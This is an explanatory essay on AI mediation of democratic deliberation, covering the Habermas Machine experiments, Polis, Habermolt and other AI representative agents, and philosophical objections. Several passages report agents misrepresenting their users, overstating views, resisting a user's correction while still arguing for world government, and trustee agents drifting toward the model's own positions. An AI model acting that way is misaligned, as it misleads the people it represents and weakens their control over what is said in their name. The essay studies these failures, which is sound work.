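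In a larger group, the victories usually differ in size. Suppose 100 residents prefer the compromise to Housing by 70–30, Housing to Flood by 60–40, and Flood to the compromise by 55–45. The chain from the compromise through Housing to Flood has a strength of 60, while Flood's direct victory over the compromise has a strength of only 55, so the compromise ranks above Flood. It also ranks above Housing, because its direct victory has a strength of 70 and the chain from Housing through Flood to the compromise has a strength of 55. The compromise therefore wins.

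The Schulze method suits a machine that writes its own candidates, because language models often produce several versions of the same idea and near-copies don't split the vote under this method. Rankings also give everyone equal weight, whereas Hyperchat gives more weight to people who sound sure. The drawback is that a nurse who depends on the 5 a.m. bus can't show in a ranking that she needs it more than someone who mildly likes it.

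### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus for every statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

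The machine's lead over amateurs was modest, and the amateurs might have done better with a round of critiques, which this experiment left out for both sides. A group of 155 outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's larger advantage was speed, since it wrote statements in seconds and people took several minutes.

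In the main experiments, which did include critiques, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked a text they had worked on, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements from a version of the machine that had received the critiques with statements from a version that had not. People ranked the statements based on their critiques higher. This is good evidence of responsiveness, because what people wrote changed the text in ways they liked.

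Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a 4–1 split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three large samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions with no mediator, and their agreement did not change.

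Opinions converged by a similar amount in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the machine may not be the only cause of the convergence. Judging a joint text may bring people together whoever writes it, which supports mediation in general more than it supports AI mediation.

Greater agreement isn't always an improvement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe, a critic of the machine, that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly.

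The survey after each round offers some evidence that people endorsed the final group statement. In two thirds of rounds, people said that it expressed their current view better than the opinion they had first written. However, they said so only minutes after reading it, and no real decision depended on their answer.

To see how the machine treated minorities, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers and measured where it fell between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, so people who objected to the first draft affected the second. People's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The weights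 show which way a statement leans, but a balanced statement could still omit the reason a minority cared about most.

The team also held a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people selected to reflect the UK population met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Groups again became less divided. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. Unlike a typical citizens' assembly, this one did not hear from experts or set aside time for finding facts.

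### What the developers concluded in 2026

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* whether the machine could ease Fishkin's trilemma between participation, equality and deliberation. They see promise on all three but don't claim to have solved the trilemma.

In the 2024 experiments, at most five people contributed opinions to each statement. Newer language models can read thousands of opinions at once, but a statement meant to win approval from thousands of people might end up short and bland. It would also be hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some that nobody held. Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. Residents could inspect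 the statements at every stage. But if one person at each table held the same unusual opinion, every table might dismiss it as a lone objection even though 100 residents shared it.

Even when every ranking counts equally, the simulated election will serve some people less well than others if the model predicts their preferences less accurately. Tessler and colleagues say that people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words are at risk. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. The machine's design also assumes that people are sincere, so someone who learns how it works might misstate her opinion to steer the result.

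The 2024 design did least for deliberation. It has no fact-checking, so if all five residents believe a flood wall costs ten times its real price, their group statement may repeat the mistake. The developers propose adding an AI that supplies vetted information or helps people express themselves, though they warn that one-to-one coaching could become manipulation. Private mediation also gives people little chance to build trust or empathy. Even so, participants in the 2024 experiments usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

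Tessler and colleagues conclude that an AI mediator should write proposals for people to criticise, approve or reject, and not make binding policy on its own. They leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

Some newer studies have tested other kinds of AI help, with mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to allocate money to charity. Members of groups with an AI facilitator were about as satisfied, and felt about as well heard, as members of groups without one. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a real-world trial in Camden, London, that drew more than 1,200 residents into a consultation on social care, but the trial used different software.

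### Polis maps opinions without writing a joint text

Polis, an open-source tool that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists among platforms for mass deliberation, leaves more of the writing to people. Participants post short statements and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike, then shows which statements divide the groups and which have support across them. To prevent hostile exchanges, it limits how much each person can post and doesn't allow direct replies.

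In the budget discussion, a resident might post "Keep the 5 a.m. buses running." Polis might find that one group wants housing first and another wants flood defences first, but that most people in each group support the buses. The software has discovered this agreement, in Enríquez and colleagues' sense, because a resident wrote the statement. Landemore notes that Taiwan's government has used Polis on issues such as regulating Uber and Airbnb, and that this led to reasonable positions the wider public could support.

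Tessler and colleagues argue that relying only on separate statements and votes can miss people's reasoning. A vote for the early buses doesn't show whether someone would give up $2 million of housing to keep them. The map also doesn't produce a written budget. If officials write it afterwards, residents may have less say over the final wording than they would with the Habermas Machine. *Habermolt* credits Fish and colleagues with a middle course, which is to publish several statements that represent a group's opinions proportionally.

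### Is judging a draft enough?

People who use the Habermas Machine can affect its result by writing opinions, ranking drafts and criticising them, but they can choose only among the drafts they are shown. For every draft that participants in the 2024 experiments saw, the software had discarded 15 others after predicting how participants would rank them. Participants couldn't see this simulated election, yet according to Tessler and colleagues it contributed more than any other part of the system to how highly people endorsed the statements.

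The circle Ana created shows how much this selection can matter. When shown two drafts at a time, the five residents choose the compromise over Housing, Housing over Flood, and Flood over the compromise. The same people, ranking honestly, can get any of the three budgets depending on which pair they see. Their views affect the result, but whoever controls the list of drafts can still decide it.

Circles may be rare, but a draft can also be missing simply because the language model never wrote it. If no draft puts flood defences first, no ranking can select one that does. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 machine had nothing to ensure a diverse set of candidates, beyond a check that stopped it from offering the same one twice. They found no sign that drafts leaning towards one side of a question pulled people that way, but their tests for bias might not reveal a missing third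 option, because it isn't on either side.

A defender could point out that human mediators also decide what to leave out of a statement, and that the outside readers in 2024 thought the human statements more likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Participants can also use their critiques to ask for whatever is missing, and the experiment with 245 people suggests that critiques work. These replies are strong for a single room but weaker for a whole city, because one model working in 200 rooms could overlook the same thing in all of them, while 200 human mediators would probably overlook different things.

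A critique also helps only if someone notices the omission. Landemore worries that in very large online deliberations people may scroll passively through comments and go along with the emerging consensus. The 2024 procedure did little to prevent this. In its last step, people chose between two statements the machine had written, and someone who disliked both could rate them low but couldn't stop one from winning.

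Judging drafts would give people much more agency if they could also reject all of them or add their own. A city could put "none of these" on the ballot, let any resident submit a statement, and publish the drafts that the software discarded. Organisers could run the software several times on the same opinions. If housing came first in one run and flood defences in the next, they would know that the budget was being decided by chance in the drafting rather than by the residents.

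These safeguards would take up more of people's time, which AI mediation is supposed to save. *Habermolt* points out that participants must already read, write and come back as a discussion develops, however fast the mediator works. A nurse on night shifts may not be able to do even that.

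## The case for AI representatives that speak for absent people

Supporters of AI representatives begin with decisions that people like the night-shift nurse would miss anyway. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, cite a tenants' committee voting on a rent increase and an online community rewriting its rules. The people affected usually learn of such decisions afterwards. An agent that had interviewed the nurse once could join hundreds of these discussions for her, and she could later change what it had said.

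This argument compares the agent with having no representation. Low and Duys want to use agents where nobody comes because people are too expensive to convene, not to replace people who are already in the room. By that comparison, even a mediocre agent may increase the nurse's agency, since it would at least mention the 5 a.m. bus. But an agent that gets her views badly wrong is worse than no representation, because the other participants will think they have heard from her.

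### Hidalgo's digital twins

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, came up with the idea in January 2018 and presented it in a TED talk. *Augmented Democracy* starts from the disappointing record of direct democracy online. Madrid let residents decide how to invest about €30 million, but in a city of millions only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. For over a decade, the Chilean website Senador Virtual asked citizens simple questions about bills in the senate, and each bill drew only a few thousand votes. People had the technology to take part but lacked the time and attention, and holding more votes would have left less attention for each one.

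Hidalgo proposed a "digital twin", a program that predicts how its owner would vote on each bill before parliament. It would learn from questionnaires, from data such as reading and shopping habits, and from its owner's corrections. Owners would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, keep their data in a store they controlled, and be able to withdraw that data at any time.

Hidalgo described the system as a dial. If every digital twin copied the vote of its owner's elected representative, the system would reproduce today's democracy. Turning the dial would let twins settle more and more questions. He proposed only unofficial trials, whose results might start a debate, and said he never meant to hand democracy to "a senate of digital twins". He also thought the software wasn't ready.

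Language models have since removed much of that obstacle. In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo trained models on Brazilians' opinions about policies from the two main presidential programmes of 2022. The models predicted people's views on other policies better than the assumption that voters support whatever their candidate proposes. This improves on an ordinary ballot, where someone who votes for a party because of its hospital policy gets its bus policy too, even if she dislikes it.

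However, a twin that only votes can't take part in a deliberation, because that requires giving reasons and responding to other people's.

### A test of whether an agent is faithful

One test of whether an agent has argued as its owner would have is whether it says exactly what the owner would say. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, find this test too strict, because "keep the early bus" and "don't cut the 5 a.m. service" make the same point. It is also too lax, because small differences at each step can add up over a long exchange.

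They therefore compare outcomes. Let π stand for how the people in a group behave, and π̃ for the same group with agents in place of some or all of them. A procedure τ turns what they say into a result ω, and *Q*(ω) lists how much each participant values that result. The agents are faithful if

E[*Q*(ω) | π, τ] = E[*Q*(ω) | π̃, τ]

for every procedure τ under consideration. The E means an average over many runs, since neither people nor language models say the same thing every time. Put simply, swapping in the agent should leave everyone as well off, on average, as they would have been with the person.

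Suppose the nurse values a budget at 10 if it keeps her bus and at 0 if it doesn't. If she would save the bus in eight runs out of ten by speaking for herself, her average is 8. An agent passes her part of the list if it also averages 8, whatever words it uses.

Jarrett and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, tried this on data from the Habermas Machine project, in which 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, in groups of three to five, had written opinions and then criticised a draft group statement. The researchers trained two language models to write each person's critique from that person's opinion and the draft, and tested them on 462 people whose writing they had left out of the training data. One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger model's critique raised the same worry, while the smaller model's only praised the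 draft.

When the trained models wrote critiques in place of one person, or of everyone in the group, the estimated value of the final statement to those people barely changed. It fell significantly when untrained models wrote the critiques. The models were small by today's standards, so newer ones would probably do better.

### What the test leaves out

The experiment covered only part of a representative's job, because people wrote their own opinions and the agents took over at the critique stage. The researchers also had another model estimate how much participants would like the new statements, instead of asking the participants themselves. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that only human endorsement can establish whether an agent represents someone.

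A deeper problem is that an agent can easily pass the test when the procedure ignores the person it speaks for. In the experiment, replacing one person's critique made little difference to the final statement, even when the replacement came from the weakest untrained model. The researchers think this is because the mediator disregards unusual critiques. In the extreme case, if a procedure always split the $40 million equally, a random-word generator would count as a perfect representative of the nurse. The formal definition guards against this by requiring a match across a class of procedures, but the experiment used only one. A match is weak evidence unless researchers also show that the person could have changed the result herself. That influence is least certain for people with unusual views, who may also have the greatest need for a representative.

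The test also doesn't check whether the agent has permission. A stranger who skilfully forged the nurse's comments would pass it, and so would an agent she had tried to dismiss. Low and Duys accept that predicting a person's wishes accurately doesn't give an agent a mandate. An agent has a mandate only if the nurse has appointed it and can see what it does and stop it.

Finally, the test compares the agent with what the person would have done, including any mistakes. If she would have believed that a flood wall costs ten times its real price, a faithful agent must argue as if it did. Anything she would have gained by being there, such as learning the real price, counts only if it changes the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues built their agents to simulate deliberations so that designers could try out procedures cheaply. They explicitly do not propose the agents as substitutes for human accountability.

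### How Habermolt works

Low, Duys and colleagues put a platform named Habermolt online to see what happens when real people have such agents and can correct them. *Habermolt* (May 2026) describes the first 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, and divides the platform's work into representation, aggregation and revision.

The agent first interviews its user and keeps notes in a free-text memory, which it uses in every deliberation. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those where it judges its notes sufficient, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences for each. The user doesn't need to know that these deliberations exist. The user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about that topic.

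The interview can shape the view it is meant to record. Low and Duys give the example of a parent whose agent is preparing for a debate on banning social media for under-15s. She leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

The agents can read every opinion in a deliberation, and any agent may propose a group statement if it thinks an important position is missing. All the agents rank the proposals, and the Schulze method picks the current winner. This partly addresses the worry that whoever supplies the drafts controls the outcome, since no central model writes them. But the deliberation has no rounds, so new statements can arrive at any time. When one does, the software puts it in the middle of each agent's existing ranking until that agent next runs,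 so the nurse's ranking can temporarily include a statement that neither she nor her agent has read.

Revision lets the user edit her agent's memory, opinions, rankings and proposals whenever she likes, and the platform then recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows her the action that a language model rates as most likely to have misrepresented her. Low and Duys added revision as an afterthought but came to see it as the most important stage. They write that if people never come back to correct their agents, the agents end up reflecting the company that built the underlying model.

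### What happened when people used it

Low and colleagues found signs of this. They converted each opinion into a list of numbers and measured how closely the lists pointed in the same direction, where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that people ran on their own software, probably with a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747) as those written without consulting users.

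The researchers suspect that the models' biases were replacing the information the agents had about their users. The evidence is suggestive but thin. They had 766 opinions of the first kind and only 33 from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may hold more distinctive views to begin with. Similar opinions can also be accurate. If a nurse and a bus driver agree about the early buses, agents that represent them faithfully should sound alike.

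Giving the agent more background did not seem to help. Users with longer profiles got opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15). This complicates the case for delegation, because the agent saves its user time by working from general notes, but the opinions that sounded most individual came from interviews about the specific topic, which take some of the user's time for every decision.

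The group statements had a different weakness. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement, using ten deliberations. Two language models judged whether each statement represented each agent better than a plain draft written by a single model. They also scored how easily an official could act on the statement, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for drafted policy.

| Method | Preferred to plain draft (GPT judge) | Preferred to plain draft (Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT / Claude) |
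|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agents propose and rank | 62% | 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model drafts, with orders to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representative statements tend to be less actionable. This makes sense, because few people would object to "the city should value early transport," but park users might oppose "take $2 million from parks to keep the 5 a.m. bus." The two judges disagreed sharply about the size of this trade-off. The GPT judge rated the specific draft far less representative than Habermolt's statement, while the Claude judge rated it nearly as representative and much more useful. Low and colleagues did not ask the users to rate the statements, which could have settled the disagreement.

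Only eight of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or may never have looked at it. Low and Duys point out that people have little reason to check an agent when the outcome won't change anything, and nothing on Habermolt was binding. People might check more carefully if the outcome affected their bus service, although an agent that did more would also give them more to check.

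The few users who explained what was wrong had three main complaints. Some thought the agent had overstated their views, and one got "essential infrastructure" toned down to "supporting infrastructure". Others found their agent one-sided or couldn't follow its jargon. The platform's designers instructed agents to open with a clear claim, avoid words like "however" and never present both sides, which may explain the first two complaints. The designers hoped to prevent bland opinions, but a person who is 60% in favour of something gets an agent that sounds certain.

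Correcting an agent did not always work. When one user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent rewrote its opinion to acknowledge the history but still argued for world government, and the user gave up. Even a successful correction to an agent's memory affected only its future opinions, so the mistake could remain in every deliberation it had already joined. The platform also couldn't tell whether a user was correcting an error or had changed her mind.

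### Would people accept being represented?

Habermolt shows what volunteers did, but not whether they would rather have spoken for themselves. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 746 Americans. Each person went through three processes in random order, each on a different AI policy topic, such as deepfakes or privacy. Every process ended with a budget divided among four priorities.

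In the first process, "direct discussion", the participant argued for herself in a group chat. In the second, an agent asked her three questions and then spoke for her in a discussion among agents. In both of these processes, a separate AI system drafted a budget after each of three rounds. In the third process, a single AI model interviewed her and then wrote the budget alone.

On a ten-point scale, participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. The paper's abstract reports that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. The calculation is

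share of gap closed = (agents − single AI) / (direct discussion − single AI),

and the answer depends on which of the study's measures goes into it. The differences below are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Agents above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
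| Ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The 68% comes from one questionnaire. The share was about 58% when people had tried all three processes and rated them side by side. On every measure, they preferred having an agent to leaving everything to a single AI. They also preferred speaking for themselves to having an agent, except on fairness, where the difference was not statistically significant.

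When participants spoke for themselves, each was the only human in a chat with four AI agents playing invented people. The study therefore compared talking to AI agents with sending an AI agent to do so, and it provides little evidence about how representation by an agent compares with a meeting of neighbours. Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare representation with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't experienced in the study, and opinion split evenly.

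Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt that it had been "steamrolled". People liked being represented more, relative to direct discussion, when researchers had made their agents less cooperative. In the paper's 5,947 simulated deliberations, less cooperative agents also got their way more often, so the agents that please the people they represent may not be good for the group.

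The experiment also measured whether people changed their minds. Their preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after an agent spoke for them (p = 0.004). However, the participants could follow their agent's discussion on the screen, and the researchers asked for their reactions after each round. The result therefore doesn't show that people who are absent, such as a nurse at work, would learn almost as much by proxy.

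No one in the study filled in the budget twice with nothing in between, so some of the movement may reflect people forgetting their earlier numbers, or thinking harder because an interviewer had asked them to. The difference of 1.5 points is more informative than either total, and it favours taking part in person.

### Does the absent person deliberate?

An agent can carry the nurse's reasons to other people, but their reasons don't reach her unless she reads about them in time.

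Suppose another resident suggests replacing the 5 a.m. bus with subsidised taxis. Anthis and colleagues allowed an agent to change the position it argued for if the discussion undermined its owner's reasons, but it had to describe the new position as something she might think, and it could not accept a proposal for her. So the nurse's agent might reply that she would probably be happy with a taxi. This changes the position argued in her name before she has heard of the taxis. She may know that drivers refuse to come to her street before dawn, in which case the group would miss the objection that mattered most. The ban on accepting proposals offered little protection in the experiment, because the drafting system fixed the final budget after the third round without anyone's consent.

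In a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, the politician and writer Edmund Burke criticized a similar arrangement, "in which one set of men deliberate, and another decide" (University of Chicago Press text). He opposed voters giving binding instructions to a member of Parliament, because they would be deciding before they heard the debate. An agent that sticks to its interview notes has the same defect. It can avoid this by adapting to the debate, but then the agent has weighed the arguments instead of the nurse.

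She is better described as represented than as deliberating. If all 1,000 residents sent agents, the budget might closely reflect their views, but no human would have deliberated. That could still be better than a budget that ignores them, but the city couldn't claim the legitimacy that comes from people hearing each other out.

A defender of agents can reply that the nurse only needs to hear the arguments before the decision, not during the meeting. Her agent could tell her about the taxis and ask for her answer, and she would then be deliberating slowly, as people once did by letter. Habermolt's deliberations don't close automatically, so they can allow time for this. However, its weekly email only shows users what their own agent did and leaves out the best argument against their views.

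Low and colleagues leave open whether delegated deliberation can change the views of the people represented. A user who edits her opinion may have learned something from the group statement or from the news. Researchers could find out more by sending some users the strongest opposing argument and others only a copy of their agent's opinion, then comparing how the two groups' views change.

### Human representatives depart from their voters too

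City councillors also hear arguments that their voters never hear, and they vote without consulting those voters first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* contrasts delegates, who should do what their constituents want, with trustees, who follow their own understanding of what is best. Burke, the most famous defender of trustees, told voters in Bristol, "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment."

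Representatives who try to be delegates often fail because they don't know what voters want. Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate politicians*, asked 866 politicians in four countries to estimate public support for various policies. Across more than 10,000 estimates, the politicians made large errors and regularly misjudged which side had a majority. They were hardly more accurate than ordinary citizens, and were wrong even about their own party's voters. An agent that has spent ten minutes asking the nurse about buses may well know her view better than her councillor does.

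It is harder to defend an agent that acts as a trustee, because the judgement it exercises comes from a language model. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using 100 invented American voters. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well off the voter would be under each option. In one version they gave scores for six five-year periods and added them up with the formula

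*U* = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + … + α⁵*u*₅,

where a smaller α makes the future count for less. The model then voted for the option with the higher total.

Suppose a flood wall would score 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 for a resident as its benefits build up, while doing nothing would score 60 throughout. If α is 1, the wall wins with a total of 390 against 360. If α is 0.5, it loses with about 97 against 118. Her trustee's vote depends on α, which she may never have chosen, and on twelve scores that the model made up.

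When the trustees gave more weight to the long term, their votes on contested issues moved towards the models' own opinions. With GPT-4o, the share of votes that matched the model's default position rose from 63% to 83%. Across the models, average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On questions where experts largely agree, the trustees moved towards the experts' positions. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit of trustees. But the models' default positions already matched the experts' on all of those questions, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees were judging well or falling back on their defaults.

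Human trustees also impose their opinions, but voters can eventually remove them. According to the introduction to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke defied his constituents so often that he had no chance of winning in 1780 and withdrew from the poll. The check was imperfect, though, because his patron then found him a safe seat.

The nurse is in some ways better placed than Burke's voters. Her agent works for her alone, and she can correct or dismiss it at any time. But rivals and journalists watch a politician for mistakes, and a voter benefits from their scrutiny even if she never attends a debate. Nobody except the nurse has a reason to watch her agent, and most Habermolt users never corrected theirs. Agents built on the same model may also share its biases.

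A city could provide some of the missing scrutiny by interviewing a random sample of the people that agents had represented and comparing their answers on the topic with what their agents had said. The comparison would probably reveal a bias shared by all the agents, even if no user had ever opened the weekly email.

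## The case for keeping deliberation between people

Some critics think people stop deliberating as soon as an AI writes the text they are supposed to agree on, even if they haven't sent agents in their place. Most of these critics write about the Habermas Machine, partly because they think its developers misread the philosopher they named it after. Their arguments start from different premises, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

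### Writing and rating alone

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the machine leaves people too little to do. His argument has two premises:

- In deliberation, people defend their views to each other and answer what others say.
- People who use the Habermas Machine act only four times, twice to write and twice to rank texts, and they do all of it alone.

He concludes that the participants are not deliberating, however much they like the final statement. He compares the design to factory automation, which splits a job into small tasks to make each one cheaper. Here, people supply opinions and the software reconciles them.

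People in the experiments didn't choose the questions either. A language model generated them from the developers' examples, and the developers removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive replies. Palomo Hernández contrasts this with the political scientist Robert Dahl's condition that the members of a democratic association must control its agenda. He concedes that a group could bring its own question to the machine. Still, whoever sets the question has a lot of power. Residents asked to divide $40 million can't easily reply that the sum should be $60 million, or that the landowners by the river should pay for the flood wall.

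He also criticizes the machine's goal of producing agreed texts. Deliberation can succeed without agreement, for example when people discover that they can't reconcile their positions and decide to vote, but the machine fails if no agreement comes. Its design therefore makes agreement necessary, whereas Habermas asked only that people be open to agreeing, since someone who isn't is just trying to impose a position. Habermas also held that any result must stay open to challenge.

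This argument about agreement is weaker than the one about isolation because, as Tessler and colleagues point out, a group statement can record a disagreement. Palomo Hernández also calls the machine utilitarian because it picks the statement with the highest average predicted approval, but that describes a 2022 prototype. The 2024 version runs a ranked election, which doesn't add up approval scores. Still, his underlying complaint applies to both versions. They search for a text that fits what people already prefer, while deliberation is supposed to help people work out what to prefer.

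The argument about isolation is harder to answer. In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people in separate pods who make policy by interacting only with the machine. He thinks they would miss the most valuable part of the process, because disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value. He also notes that the 2024 experiments measured support for statements, but not whether participants came to respect or understand their opponents.

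Defenders can point out that human facilitators also select and reword. Palomo Hernández accepts that many of his criticisms apply to other organised forums, but argues that AI reproduces their faults or makes them worse.

Another reply is to give the machine a smaller role. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for finding common ground among people who are already informed. An assembly could argue face to face for several weekends and then use the machine to write a draft. That would answer the argument about isolation as long as the assembly keeps the weekend meetings, but they are the expensive part, and a council that bought the software to save money will be tempted to cut them.

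### What kind of agreement is it?

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can benefit deliberation but questions the kind of agreement a machine generates. Two people may accept a statement because each has heard the other's reasons and found them good, or because it is vague enough for both to read their own view into it. The Habermas Machine selects statements by predicting how people will rank them, and a high ranking doesn't show whether people share reasons for accepting a statement or are just reading it differently.

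Suppose a draft statement says that the city should protect residents who depend on public services. A nurse takes this to mean her bus, and a family by the river takes it to mean the flood wall. Both rank the statement first, but they disagree again as soon as someone has to allocate the money.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the results of the 2024 experiments can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model produced a framing that everyone could accept. The paper calls the finding "underdetermined" rather than wrong. That seems fair, because although participants did move closer together on the question itself, a persuasive text could cause that without anyone weighing a neighbour's reasons.

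Researchers could test this by giving the groups a related decision afterwards, such as where to spend another $2 million. People who had agreed on reasons should mostly agree on the new decision, while people who had agreed only on wording should divide as they did before.

Volpe's other concern is practical autonomy, which in Habermas's tradition means people's capacity to bind themselves by norms they have reasoned out together. Monti (2026) argues in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* that chatbots gradually reshape the language people use to assess their own needs and wants, which could erode this capacity. For example, the nurse writes that she will lose her job without the 5 a.m. bus, and the draft says that residents "value early transport". After enough drafts like this, she may start to think of her need as a preference. Monti warns that pushing a particular moral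 vocabulary through chatbots could become a new form of domination.

A human facilitator might have softened the nurse's words in the same way, but the nurse could have asked why. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes letting people question software in a similar way. Every draft would name its unresolved value conflicts and link each clause to the contributions behind it. To check a link, the software would rewrite the clause without that contribution and compare the two versions. Participants could challenge three clauses per round, or more if they belonged to an under-represented group.

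Wajdi Zaghouani proposes this as a blueprint and wants others to test it. It might help the nurse get the word "need" back into the text, but it wouldn't show that her neighbours had accepted her need as a reason.

### Politics without organisations

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) object to much more than one machine. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises their position, faith in technical solutions takes the politics out of public decisions and removes the bodies that stand between individuals and the state. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

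- People with little money or status gain power mainly by organising, in unions, parties, tenants' groups and movements.
- Deliberation tools take in individuals one at a time and have no place for an organisation.
- If governments treat these tools as the proper way to hear the public, organisations will lose influence.
- The people who most need organisations will therefore lose influence too, even if the tool gives each of them an equal say.

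In the budget discussion, a drivers' union could threaten to strike over the early buses, and a passengers' group could fill the council chamber. Both could also take the argument to people who weren't there. In a mixed deliberation, the same people would take part as individual residents in separate rooms. Palomo Hernández considers organisations like these indispensable for connecting a small forum to the wider public. *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly criticises researchers for concentrating on deliberation and selection by lot when they should be studying enduring publics and how these shape collective behaviour.

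Most of this objection would apply equally to a citizens' assembly that used only pencils and paper. AI makes it matter more by making such forums cheap enough to use for almost any decision. The objection also doesn't account for the people whom organisations leave out. The nurse may not belong to any passengers' group, and the organisations also include property developers' lobbies.

The two kinds of politics can also work together. Lafont (2020) suggests in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* that existing movements could use citizens' assemblies strategically, alongside strikes, lawsuits and newspaper articles. A union could likewise use linked rooms to let 5,000 members work out their demands before it bargains. Whether the software weakens organisations would then depend on who owns it and who convenes the deliberation.

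### Can an AI be a partner in deliberation?

Most baseball fans found the Infobot helpful, but being a partner in *democratic* deliberation may require more than that. Several published works supply the parts of an argument that no present AI qualifies:

- Partners in democratic deliberation owe each other reasons because together they will impose a decision on one another.
- A partner must therefore answer to the others and live under the result.
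- An AI does neither.
- An AI therefore can't be a partner, however good its arguments are.

Lafont defends the starting point by comparing politics with science. Scientists can ignore views disproved long ago, because only the quality of the reasons matters. But citizens coerce people who have an equal right to make the law, so they owe all of them a justification, including the ill-informed. By the same reasoning, the least informed resident has a place in the discussion because the budget binds her, but even the best-informed model doesn't get a place by being right. Better AI reasoning would therefore not weaken the argument.

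Another argument is that AI can't be held accountable. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) treats accountability as a relation between agents that involves being responsible for one's choices and answering for them. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), language models have no moral responsibility for what they produce, so nobody can meaningfully hold them to account. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) adds that legitimacy comes from reciprocal public discourse, which AI cannot engage in. Drawing on Habermas's theory, Monti similarly argues that a chatbot adapts to what people type but doesn't reflect on its own norms and change course because of them.

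Suppose a resident argues against the flood wall and persuades the group. If she is wrong, her own cellar may flood, and next year she will have to face the neighbours she persuaded. A contributor agent that made the same case would lose nothing, and the city might have replaced it by then.

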